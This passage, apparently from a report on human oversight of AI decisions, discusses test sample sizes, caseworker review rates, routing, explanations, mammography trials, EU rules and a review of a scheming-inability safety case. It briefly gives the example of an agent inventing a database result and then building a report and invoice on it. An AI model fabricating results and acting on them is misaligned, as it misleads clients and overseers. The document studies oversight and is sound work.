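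If test and use differ only in their mix of cases, an organisation can correct for the difference. In Strigini and colleagues' example, 20 percent of the cancers in the trial are difficult, compared with 10 percent in ordinary screening, so readers miss 23.5 percent of cancers in the trial and 18.9 percent in screening. Anyone who knows the miss rate for each kind of cancer can calculate one figure from the other. This correction doesn't work if the miss rates for each kind change, as they might when readers go from a trial with many cancers to a clinic where cancer is rare.

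Testing each model where people will use it would fix much of this problem for hospitals that can afford the testing, but the results go out of date.

### Errors too rare to find

Some errors are so harmful that an organisation can accept them only if they are extremely rare, and showing that they are rare takes a very large test. Suppose a model handles n independent test cases without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

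(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. For the benefits agency, that would mean up to 30 failures a month. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the agency needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim.

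Someone also has to determine the right answer for each test case. At 12 minutes a file, checking 30,000 claims would take 6,000 hours, which is all the review time the agency's five caseworkers have in ten months.

The rule also gives a more favorable result than real testing can support. It assumes that test cases are independent, but 30,000 scans from 3,000 patients provide less information than 30,000 scans from 30,000 patients. It also assumes that the test cases resemble future ones. If the developer updates the model, the earlier error-free run is evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two versions behave alike.

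Measuring common errors takes a much smaller sample. If a model makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 representative cases, its true error rate is probably between about 0.5 and 1.8 percent, which is precise enough for many decisions. An ordinary test can therefore show that a model is good at reading payslips, but not that it will almost never do something disastrous.

### Agents and the actions nobody thought to test

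Disastrous errors are especially hard to test for in an AI agent, because the agent chooses its own series of actions. If it has ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, it can take 10²⁰ different paths. A computer checking a billion paths a second would need more than 3,000 years to finish. Real agents have even more choices, since each action can include any text or command.

Testers can estimate an agent's failure rate from a sample of tasks, just as a hospital does from a sample of scans. They don't need to check every path, since most are senseless or practically identical. But the sample has to represent what people will ask the agent to do, and people buy agents partly to give them jobs nobody planned for. Mitchell and colleagues argue that no developer can list all the possible action sequences and failures of a system built to be so flexible. They add that testing agents thoroughly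 costs far more than testing systems that give a single answer, and that most organisations can't afford it.

Small error rates also accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only about 90 percent of the time, if the errors are independent. It may notice and repair some of its mistakes, but it may also build on them. For example, an agent might invent the result of a database search, then rely on that result to write a report, send the report to a client and issue an invoice.

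Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people have to assess an agent's actions while it runs. That means overseers, who often can't keep up with the agent, have to catch the failures that testers didn't foresee.

### Accurate on average, and for whom

A good average can include very bad results for a small group. Suppose 500 of the benefits agency's 10,000 monthly claims come from people with irregular incomes, and the model is wrong on 22 percent of these and 2 percent of the rest. It makes 110 errors in the small group and 190 in the large one, for an overall error rate of 3 percent. This meets the agency's standard, but claimants with irregular incomes are 11 times as likely as others to get a wrong proposal.

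The agency can set separate standards only for groups it thought to record, and smaller groups give weaker evidence. If a group makes up 2 percent of 30,000 test cases, all without failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of only 1 in 200 on that group's failure rate.

Buyers of medical AI often can't look up results by demographic group. Price cites a study of all 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Fewer than a third came with results by sex, fewer than a quarter with results by age, and almost none with results by race or ethnicity.

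Accuracy tests also measure only how often a model agrees with a set of reference answers. If the agency's caseworkers wrongly refused a certain kind of claim for years, and the agency trains and tests a model on their past decisions, then a model that refuses those claims too will score well, and correct approvals will count as errors.

Even a correct prediction may not justify a decision. A risk score might accurately predict how often people with a certain record reoffend, but that doesn't settle whether a judge may give one of them a longer sentence because of the score. Price (2024) points out in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* that patients would probably like their doctor to put their individual outcomes ahead of the system's overall accuracy, and that some may want a human to decide for the sake of their dignity. Lowering the error rate doesn't resolve these objections, and neither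 does adding a reviewer who signs without reading.

### Letting a good model run without routine review

BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve an AI system's outputs before anyone acts on them. Price thinks clinicians often can't provide this oversight. In an interview with Michigan Law, he gave the example of a tool that does the work of an ophthalmologist but needs an ophthalmologist to check its answers. "You just lost the value of the tool," he said. He therefore proposes testing such systems with minimal oversight by clinicians.

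Suppose a rural clinic has 1,000 patients with diabetes, 100 of whom have a treatable eye disease, and a visiting specialist has time to see 200 people. If she must confirm every result, the clinic can screen only 200 patients and will find about 20 of the 100 with the disease. If a model instead screens everyone alone, detects 85 of the 100, and wrongly flags 90 healthy patients, she has time to see all 175 people it flags. Nobody will check the 15 patients the model misses, but the clinic will find about four times as many cases as it would with full review.

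Under guidance that the FDA issued in 2022 and has since revised, some software was not regulated as a medical device because it gave clinicians enough information to evaluate its recommendations for themselves. Price objects that this depends on a clinician with the time, training and inclination to do so, a concern that applies even where specialists are plentiful. Without such a clinician, the patient is treated using software that neither the regulator nor a clinician has scrutinized.

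Lobel (2024), a law professor, goes much further in *Automation Rights*. She wants the law to recognise a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people. She complains that lawmakers judge AI's failures in absolute terms and rarely compare them with those of the people it would replace. In her view, some high-stakes decisions should even exclude human intervention.

She is right to demand a comparison, and the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found when people joined a more accurate AI give her some support. Her examples are weaker. She cites a US government estimate that human error causes 94 percent of serious road crashes, but that figure leaves out the crashes that drivers prevent and those that software would add. She also cites a rule that lets aircraft fly as little as 1,000 feet apart vertically if an autopilot is flying them, but the pilots are still in the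 cockpit overseeing it.

One proposal from research on people and automation is that a model should be used for high-stakes decisions only once it is nearly perfect and clearly better than a skilled person. Below that level, it is reliable enough to make its overseer complacent but still makes errors that she needs to catch. Her complacency hardly matters once the model meets both conditions. But a model can be better than any person while being far from perfect. A program that is wrong in one case out of five may still beat every expert at a difficult prediction.

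The break-even error rate gives a more useful threshold. With the benefits agency's caseworkers, review does more harm than good once the model's error rate is below about 2.4 percent, if all errors are equally serious. A model can meet that threshold without being nearly perfect, and a test with 1,000 representative claims could show that it did. But the threshold depends on how often the caseworkers correct errors and how often they add them, and testing the model can't measure either rate. Better reviewers would make review worthwhile at a much lower error rate, so the agency shouldn't treat its present reviewers' results as fixed.

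The case for dropping routine review is strongest when the remaining errors are mild or easy to reverse. In 2018, New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year, planned to let software accept straightforward claims without human review and send the rest to staff. The software could wrongly accept a claim, which would cost the corporation some money, but it could not refuse one, and so could not make the kind of mistake that might leave an injured person without treatment.

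The case for replacing human review with testing is weak for agents that can do irreversible damage in ways nobody has tested, for models used in conditions far from those their developers tested, and for decisions where the person affected is owed a human judgment. It also depends on the organisation that runs the model. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for one of its models. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They argue that tests show how a model behaved at one point in time, and that industries such as aviation and nuclear power never accept product tests without evidence about the organisation and its processes. A hospital that stops reviewing each scan would need to show, for example, who retests the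 software after an update and who has the authority to switch it off. Uber's test unit lacked a safety division and a safety plan, and a better score for its pedestrian detector would not have provided either.

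## What testing the overseer can and cannot show

The benefits agency has to test its caseworkers to find out how often they correct errors and how often they add them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible tests, from a simple checklist to a full experiment.

### Checklists and experiments

A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer has been told about her tendency to trust the system too much, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. An overseer who approves every output within a second could satisfy all three. Langer and colleagues point out that the list also has no obvious stopping point, because an auditor could go on to ask about the overseer's skills, the longest shift she may work, and ever finer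 details.

In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs, step in when they should, and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, such as two kinds of explanation. Such studies need people trained to run them, and the results from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues worry particularly about small businesses, which may have nobody to work out whether they comply. They add that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible.

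One suggestion is to run an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. That seems right, but a checklist is better at showing that an oversight arrangement is inadequate than at showing that it works. If a file takes 12 minutes to read and caseworkers have 3.6 minutes, the agency doesn't need an experiment to know that they can't read most files properly.

### A test at the benefits agency

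The agency first has to decide what kind of oversight it wants from its caseworkers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding kinds of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results with the system than the person or the system would alone. To test the first, the agency could switch the model off and see whether caseworkers can still decide claims. But it wants to know whether review improves on the model alone, so it has to measure both r and f.

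The agency draws 1,000 files at random from recent claims. Two experienced officials decide each claim separately, without seeing the model's proposal, and then settle any disagreements. The agency attaches a correct proposal to 800 of the files and a wrong one to the other 200. It copies the wrong ones from mistakes the model has made, since invented mistakes may be easier to spot. Five caseworkers then spend two days reviewing 200 files each, using their normal software at their normal pace.

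The agency sets the threshold before anyone sees the results. A minimum correction rate isn't enough, because a caseworker who overruled every proposal would correct every error. The agency instead limits the final error rate, calculated using the model's real error rate of 3 percent rather than the test's 20 percent. The caseworkers pass if the final rate is below 3 percent.

Suppose they correct 80 of the 200 wrong proposals and overrule 8 of the 800 correct ones. Then r is 40 percent, f is 1 percent, and the final error rate is 2.77 percent, which passes. But with only eight false overrides, the 95 percent confidence interval for f runs from about 0.5 to 2 percent. Even if r is exactly 40 percent, the final error rate could be anywhere from 2.3 to 3.7 percent, so the agency still doesn't know whether review reduces errors.

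Adding more wrong proposals to the test wouldn't solve this, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the correct ones. To show that a false-override rate of 1 percent is below the break-even level of about 1.24 percent, the agency would need nearly 7,000 correct files, even if it already knew r. It would also need more than five caseworkers to generalise to future staff, because one careless person could have made most of the eight false overrides.

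The audit of shared errors that Amoei and colleagues propose has the same difficulty. It should pass a clinician and a model whose errors are truly independent. At their example error rates, however, such a pair passes only 3 percent of 1,000-case audits and 60 percent of 20,000-case audits, because the whole confidence interval must lie below the limit. To pass with 1,000 cases, the pair can make no more than two shared errors, although seven are expected. If the interval straddles the limit, Amoei and colleagues advise the hospital to audit more cases or restrict what it uses the model for.

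The rare pass would still be strong evidence, because the pair in the example, with about twice the expected number of shared errors, would almost never share two or fewer.

### READY and the reviewer it assumes

An organisation can also test the supervised system as a whole, including its rule for deciding which cases a person reviews. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Scale AI, proposes a procedure for this called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. The organisation states how reliable the final results must be, then looks for the cheapest review rule that achieves that reliability.

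The researchers tried READY on 750 clinical audits. In each one, an AI agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence in the answer. The rule was to accept answers above a certain confidence and send the rest to a clinician:

reliability = (share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases) + (share reviewed × success rate of review)

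For each of 16 AI systems, Chatrath and colleagues used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold and the other half to test it. A system passed only if the lower 95 percent confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76 percent.

No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Under READY, an organisation can either measure the success rate of review or state an assumed rate, and the researchers assumed 90 percent. They disclose this and repeated the calculation with other values. The table gives some of the results.

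| AI system | Accuracy without review | Share reviewed if review succeeds 90% of the time | Share reviewed if review succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 68.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% (fails) | 37.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 100% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 100% |

The paper emphasises the first two rows. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review, because its stated confidence is a poorer guide to which of its answers are wrong. Testing accuracy alone would not reveal this difference.

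The last column matters more for human oversight. If review succeeds 80 percent of the time, nine of the 16 systems can pass only by sending every case to a clinician, so the organisation might as well not have deployed them. GLM-5.2 passes only under the more pessimistic assumption, which makes it send more cases to review.

Ninety percent is also a demanding assumption. The published figures imply that Sonnet 5 was right in about 84 percent of the cases the rule accepted. If its overall accuracy was the same in both halves of the data, it was right in about 46 percent of the cases sent to review. To raise that to 90 percent, clinicians would have to correct more than 80 percent of its errors. If they corrected 40 percent, as the benefits agency's caseworkers did, review would succeed about two-thirds of the time, and Sonnet 5 would be close to failing. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge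 that the cases sent to review may be harder than average, but a single assumed success rate does not account for this.

A hospital could use READY to test its own clinicians by giving them the cases that the rule would send them and checking whether their reviews succeed often enough. By the researchers' calculation, Sonnet 5 passes if review succeeds at least 67.7 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4 needs 80.5 percent.

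### Why test results may not hold at work

A fifth of the proposals in the benefits agency's test were wrong, so a caseworker taking it soon learns to expect errors. In her ordinary work, she sees only about three errors a day in a hundred files. Research on older automation suggests that she will catch a smaller share of errors when they are this rare. She may also overrule fewer correct proposals. The test could therefore overstate both r and f, and the agency couldn't tell whether the final error rate would be higher or lower than the test implied.

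A test with a realistic mix of files avoids this problem, but most of the files contain no error and so don't help measure the correction rate. A thousand files would include only 30 errors, and if the caseworkers corrected 12 of them, the true correction rate could be anywhere from 25 to 58 percent.

People are also likely to take more care when they know someone is scoring them, and the test has none of the phone calls or queues of a normal day. The agency could plant errors in ordinary work without telling the caseworkers, but it would have to make sure none reached a claimant.

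Even an accurate result applies only to the conditions tested. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, physicians did much worse once the AI began to fail, and a test limited to the first ten recordings would have missed this. Similarly, the benefits agency's caseworkers might pass a test in an ordinary month, then correct only half the proportion of errors when the rules change and calls increase.

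Some decisions have no agreed right answer against which to score the overseer. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats a result as unfair if women's selection rate is less than 80 percent of men's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so by the provider's measure the overseer should object. But inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, and the employer may reasonably think the process was fair. Courts that apply discrimination law may use yet another measure. The only way to check whether a judge's decision was correct is through another legal procedure.

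The benefits agency could drop the files its two officials disagreed on, but these are probably the files that require the most judgment. Even when there is a reference answer, the result depends on how success is defined. When Chatrath and colleagues stopped counting a correct answer as a success if the agent had made a serious procedural mistake in reaching it, the average share of cases sent to review rose from 53 to 70 percent.

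### Meeting a target without better judgment

Suppose a manager at the agency suspects that caseworkers are approving proposals without reading them, and orders them to change at least 5 percent. They now change 217 of 10,000 proposals a month, so they have to change another 283. If they pick these at random from the proposals they would have approved, they will correct about 5 more errors and add about 278. The agency meets its target, and the number of wrong decisions nearly doubles, from 277 to 550.

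Other simple targets are just as easy to meet. Caseworkers can stay under a maximum override rate by approving more, and can meet a minimum reading time by leaving a file open while they do something else. A test using files with known errors is harder to cheat, because the agency can count both the errors that caseworkers correct and the ones they add. But if the agency uses the same files every year, staff will come to recognise them.

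Providers may have a similar incentive. Laux and Ruschemeier think that a provider could try to comply with the AI Act's rule on automation bias by designing its system to make overseers doubt its outputs. Overseers would then overrule more outputs, including correct ones, which would harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions.

### What the law and the standards ask for

The Act makes providers responsible for enabling overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but tiredness, workload, training and the overseer's accountability for results can also contribute to the bias, and the deployer largely controls these. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers have a duty here too, because Article 26 requires them to choose competent overseers and support them. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation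 bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet its duty just by adding a warning to the manual. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which in their view means that somebody has to check whether the warning works. The rule would still be difficult to enforce, because a regulator could rarely prove automation bias from one bad decision, and recreating the overseer's work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could, for example, look at how quickly an overseer made her decisions.

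They want the technical standards under the Act to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence, including evidence on biases that the Act doesn't name, such as algorithm aversion. They suggest that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require anything so expensive. As an alternative, they propose a checklist based on current research and verified by psychologists.

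Testing the overseer would be better than asking whether there is a stop button, but the research doesn't always provide clear guidance. For instance, Vaccaro and colleagues' two reviews reached different conclusions about whether explanations help.

The European standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August, with comments due by 7 October. According to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, the drafters had earlier planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in a single part, but human oversight now has its own. DIN says the draft contains terminology, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector. A standard that covers both hiring software and software that reads medical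 scans could require evidence that oversight works, but it probably can't set a correction rate for radiologists. Langer and colleagues also mention an international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, which was a committee draft in 2025.

### How long a pass lasts

If the benefits agency's caseworkers pass a large enough test, the agency can reasonably believe that they probably leave fewer errors than the model would alone, as long as the staff, their pace, the model version and the type of claim stay the same. It can't assume the same of new staff, a heavier workload or an updated model.

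Chatrath and colleagues attach to each pass a record of the conditions under which the organisation obtained it. If only the required reliability or the assumed success rate of review changes, the organisation can recalculate from its existing data. If the agent, its tools or the kind of cases change materially, it has to repeat the test. Amoei and colleagues likewise want a new audit after every material change to the model, and concede that this will be hardest where vendors update often. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to retest when nothing obvious has changed, or when only the staff have changed.

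If the agency's provider makes a material update to the model every three months, a pass is valid for three months at most. The agency doesn't have enough review time to repeat a precise test that often. Having two officials separately decide 7,000 files, at 12 minutes per file for each official, would take 2,800 hours, and the five caseworkers together have only 1,800 hours of review time in a quarter.

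Testing can identify poor overseers. Caseworkers who miss most of the errors in a two-day test, when they expect mistakes and know that someone is checking, will probably miss at least as large a share in an ordinary week.

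## Changing how the review is done

When caseworkers do poorly on a test, the cause may be how the review is done rather than who does it. The agency can also change when caseworkers see the model's answer, what they see with it, which files they get, and who else reads those files. Researchers have tested two changes on real patients in breast-cancer screening: using a model to decide how many people read an image, and adding an independent reader. Airports add fake weapons to the X-ray images that their staff check every day. Most of the evidence on judging a case before seeing the model's answer, on explanations, and on redesigned screens comes from experiments with written cases, stored images or paper mock-ups.

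### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A caseworker who sees the model's answer first may anchor on it. One remedy is to hide the answer until she has recorded her own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes a person think before accepting an answer. Other forms make her wait for the answer or request it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested all three forms in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people doing an online task about cutting carbohydrates from meals. Participants given a forcing step accepted wrong suggestions less often than those who saw only the AI's answer and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefit was also larger for people who like thinking hard.

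In an earlier trial by Sherbino and colleagues (2014), teaching medical students forcing strategies against their own biases did not reduce their diagnostic errors. The trial involved no AI, and the students had to remember to apply the strategies, whereas Buçinca's software left people no choice. The null result is therefore stronger evidence against training than against hiding the answer. Forcing also can't supply missing knowledge, which, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, contributes to diagnostic failure about as much as bias does.

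Later trials of hiding the AI's answer at first have been disappointing. In the heart-sound experiment, judging first made no difference overall. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Some answered first and then saw the AI's suggestion. The others saw the suggestion first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same either way. Xu and colleagues still recommend judging first, because a larger share of those who saw the AI's suggestion first followed it every time it was wrong, though among the lay people that difference could be due to chance.

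In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if the physician or the AI answers first, using 70 American physicians and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. They scored 75 percent without AI, 82 percent when they answered first and then revised their answers, and 85 percent when the model answered first. The 3-point difference between the last two scores could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

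That result favours the opposite of cognitive forcing, but the model was usually right on these cases. If it had often been wrong, reviewers might have done better by judging each case before seeing the model's answer.

Judging first also takes time. Among physicians who followed the instructions, it added about a minute and a half to a case that otherwise took ten and a half minutes. It would add much more at the benefits agency, where caseworkers would need 12 minutes for each claim instead of 3.6. In return, the agency would have a record of what its staff decide unaided, which it needs for an audit of shared errors, and the staff would keep practising the job.

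### How the clinician's answer can influence the model

The order of answering can also make the model's answers less independent. In Everett and colleagues' sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all of a physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the model answered second and 3 percent when it answered first. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 percent. Both comparisons used lists from physicians who had answered without AI.

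The model had explicit instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer, but it received both in the same message, and the instruction evidently wasn't enough. The sample is small, and the researchers planned the analysis only after seeing the transcripts, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

A hospital can avoid the problem by giving the model the case without the physician's answer and revealing both answers afterwards. Amoei and colleagues similarly recommend that clinicians judge the case first or in parallel with the model.

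### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help a reviewer see when the model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this on 457 American hospital clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased. One tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

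The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and biased predictions with explanations lowered it by 9.1. The difference of 2.3 points was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The highlighting in the explanations could show that a biased model was relying on something irrelevant, but most clinicians apparently didn't draw that conclusion.

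Language models can explain an answer in fluent prose, which may make matters worse. In a study by Xu and colleagues, lay participants each saw 12 images, and the AI was wrong on two. The table shows how seeing the AI's suggestion changed their accuracy.

| What participants saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and its confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
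| The same, with a language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. That helped overall because the AI was wrong on only one image in six. On these figures, the explanation would have done more harm than good only if the AI had been wrong more than about 42 percent of the time. But an overseer's job is to catch errors, and the explanation made people worse at that. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and the language model supported the mistake by describing how the mole's two halves didn't match.

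The doctors' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues describe this as resilience, but the doctors may simply have had little accuracy to lose, since their first diagnosis without AI was right only 11.5 percent of the time. They deferred to the AI less than medical students did on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise protects people.

### Letting the model choose which cases people review

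The agency's caseworkers have time to read only 3,000 of the 10,000 claims properly. The agency could send them the proposals with the lowest confidence and let the model decide the other 7,000 alone, as in Chatrath and colleagues' READY procedure. This approach, called routing, addresses the shortage of time and can also keep people from adding errors where the model is reliable. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard proposed such a division after AI help brought no average improvement among 227 radiologists.

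Suppose that 240 of the model's 300 errors are among the 3,000 least confident proposals, and that caseworkers who have 12 minutes for each file correct 70 percent of the errors they see, or 168. If they still overrule 1 percent of the correct proposals they review, they introduce 28 new errors. That leaves 160 wrong decisions for the month, compared with 277 when the same staff skim everything. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its errors, the 3,000 files would contain only 90 errors, and 266 wrong decisions would remain.

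The strongest evidence for routing comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

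AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with ordinary screening, and cut the radiologists' reading by 44 percent. To learn what each method had missed, the researchers counted interval cancers over the next two years. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between a normal result and the next screening round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer.

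Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, emphasises a 12 percent drop in interval cancers. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, because the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. It does show that the rate was very unlikely to be more than 20 percent higher, which was the limit the researchers set. That is a very good result for a method that saves nearly half of the reading.

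It is less clear how much the extra detections help patients. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless cancers.

MASAI tested a cautious kind of routing, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so its results don't show that a model can safely clear women by itself. The software also marked the images as well as routing them, and the trial can't separate the effect of the marking from that of the routing.

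A Spanish study went further and let the software clear low-risk mammograms without a human reading them. According to the Institut national du cancer (2026), radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 percent and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But the rate of women called back for more tests rose by 14.8 percent, and the researchers could not show that it stayed within the limit they had set. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the share of recalled women who had cancer held steady. The higher detection rate doesn't measure how many cancers were in the mammograms nobody read. To find out, researchers need to follow the women long enough to count interval cancers, as in MASAI.

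### Errors made with confidence

Routing fails when the model is wrong and confident. In the agency's example, the 7,000 proposals that nobody reads include 60 errors. The correction rate for these errors is zero, however good the caseworkers are.

Such errors can multiply without changing the number of files that people receive. When the government changes the income rules, the model keeps applying the old ones, perhaps with the same confidence as before, and its errors rise from 300 to 900. If the 600 extra errors are spread evenly across all claims, 420 of them are in the unread files, which brings the total number of errors that reach claimants unread to 480. To guard against this, the agency could read 300 of the confident proposals at random each month. It would find about three errors in an ordinary month and 21 in the month after the rule change, and the reading would take a tenth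 of its review time.

Better models don't necessarily fix the problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography model, the older of which appears to be the one used in MASAI. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45 percent. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would still have gone to a single reader.

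Many interval cancers are impossible to see at screening, so no routing rule could catch them all. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 interval cancers and found no sign of cancer in 19. The AI correctly located 16 of the 46. In another 11 it marked the wrong place, which could send the image to a second reader but draw her attention to healthy tissue.

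### A second reader

Having two people read each case protects against one person's lapse. European guidelines recommend it for mammograms, but according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries struggle to find enough radiologists.

The effect of using two reviewers depends largely on what happens when they disagree. Suppose two caseworkers at the benefits agency review every claim separately. Each corrects 40 percent of the model's errors and overrules 1 percent of its correct proposals, and their mistakes are independent.

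| Rule | Errors left in | Errors added | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker reviews | 180 | 97 | 277 |
| Either of two can overrule the model | 108 | 193 | 301 |
| Both must agree to overrule it | 252 | 1 | 253 |
| A senior official settles disagreements and is right 90% of the time | 122 | 20 | 143 |

If either caseworker can overrule the model, the agency ends up with slightly more errors than the 300 it would have with no review. That rule makes sense when wrongly stopping an action does little harm, which may be true of the biometric matches that the EU AI Act requires two people to verify. The senior official is much more effective and would see only about 336 files a month. But the agency would need twice as many caseworkers to keep the same pace. Two people with the same training would also probably miss many of the same errors, so the real gains would be smaller.

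A model can also be the extra reader. In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the three readers did better than the conventional arrangement. Withholding the AI's result during the initial reading kept it from anchoring the radiologists, and the discussion let them reject its false alarms.

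Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements between a clinician and a language model to an independent second clinician. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, exactly one of the two is wrong in 140, a manageable number for the second clinician to read. The 15 cases where both are wrong would reach her only if the two wrong answers differed.

Leaving the decision to the first reader wastes part of the benefit. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, gave 901 people advice from computer programs on tasks such as judging whether a person in a photograph was over 21. Some programs made mistakes where people usually do. Others were equally accurate but made mistakes only where most people are right. When a program disagreed with them, participants were less likely to change their minds if its errors were unlike their own. The programs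 with unfamiliar errors still improved accuracy slightly more, because they disagreed more often on questions that people got wrong, but participants did not follow much of their good advice. People who have seen a program make a ridiculous mistake may reasonably distrust it, even on the cases where they most need its help.

### Planting known errors

Airport baggage screeners almost never see a real bomb. To keep them alert, software called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. The software then notifies the screener that she has found or missed an artificial threat, and her employer gets a running measure of how many she finds.

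The method is meant to counter the inattention that comes with rare errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. Later laboratory work by Wolfe and Van Wert suggests that much of this difference arises because people more readily answer that nothing is there when targets are rare. When targets are common, people miss fewer of them but raise more false alarms.

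For the benefits agency, that side effect could outweigh the gain. If planted errors raised the caseworkers' correction rate from 40 to 50 percent but also raised their false-override rate from 1 to 1.4 percent, wrong decisions would rise from 277 to 286.

Five planted files a day would take each caseworker only 18 minutes, or 5 percent of her review time. The agency would need 500 realistic planted files a month. It would learn each month what share of the planted errors its staff catch in normal working conditions, which a two-day test can't show. But nobody can plant a kind of error that the agency hasn't thought of. Airports use the method routinely, but that is weak evidence of how it would affect people who review AI decisions about benefits or patients.

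### Limits on workload

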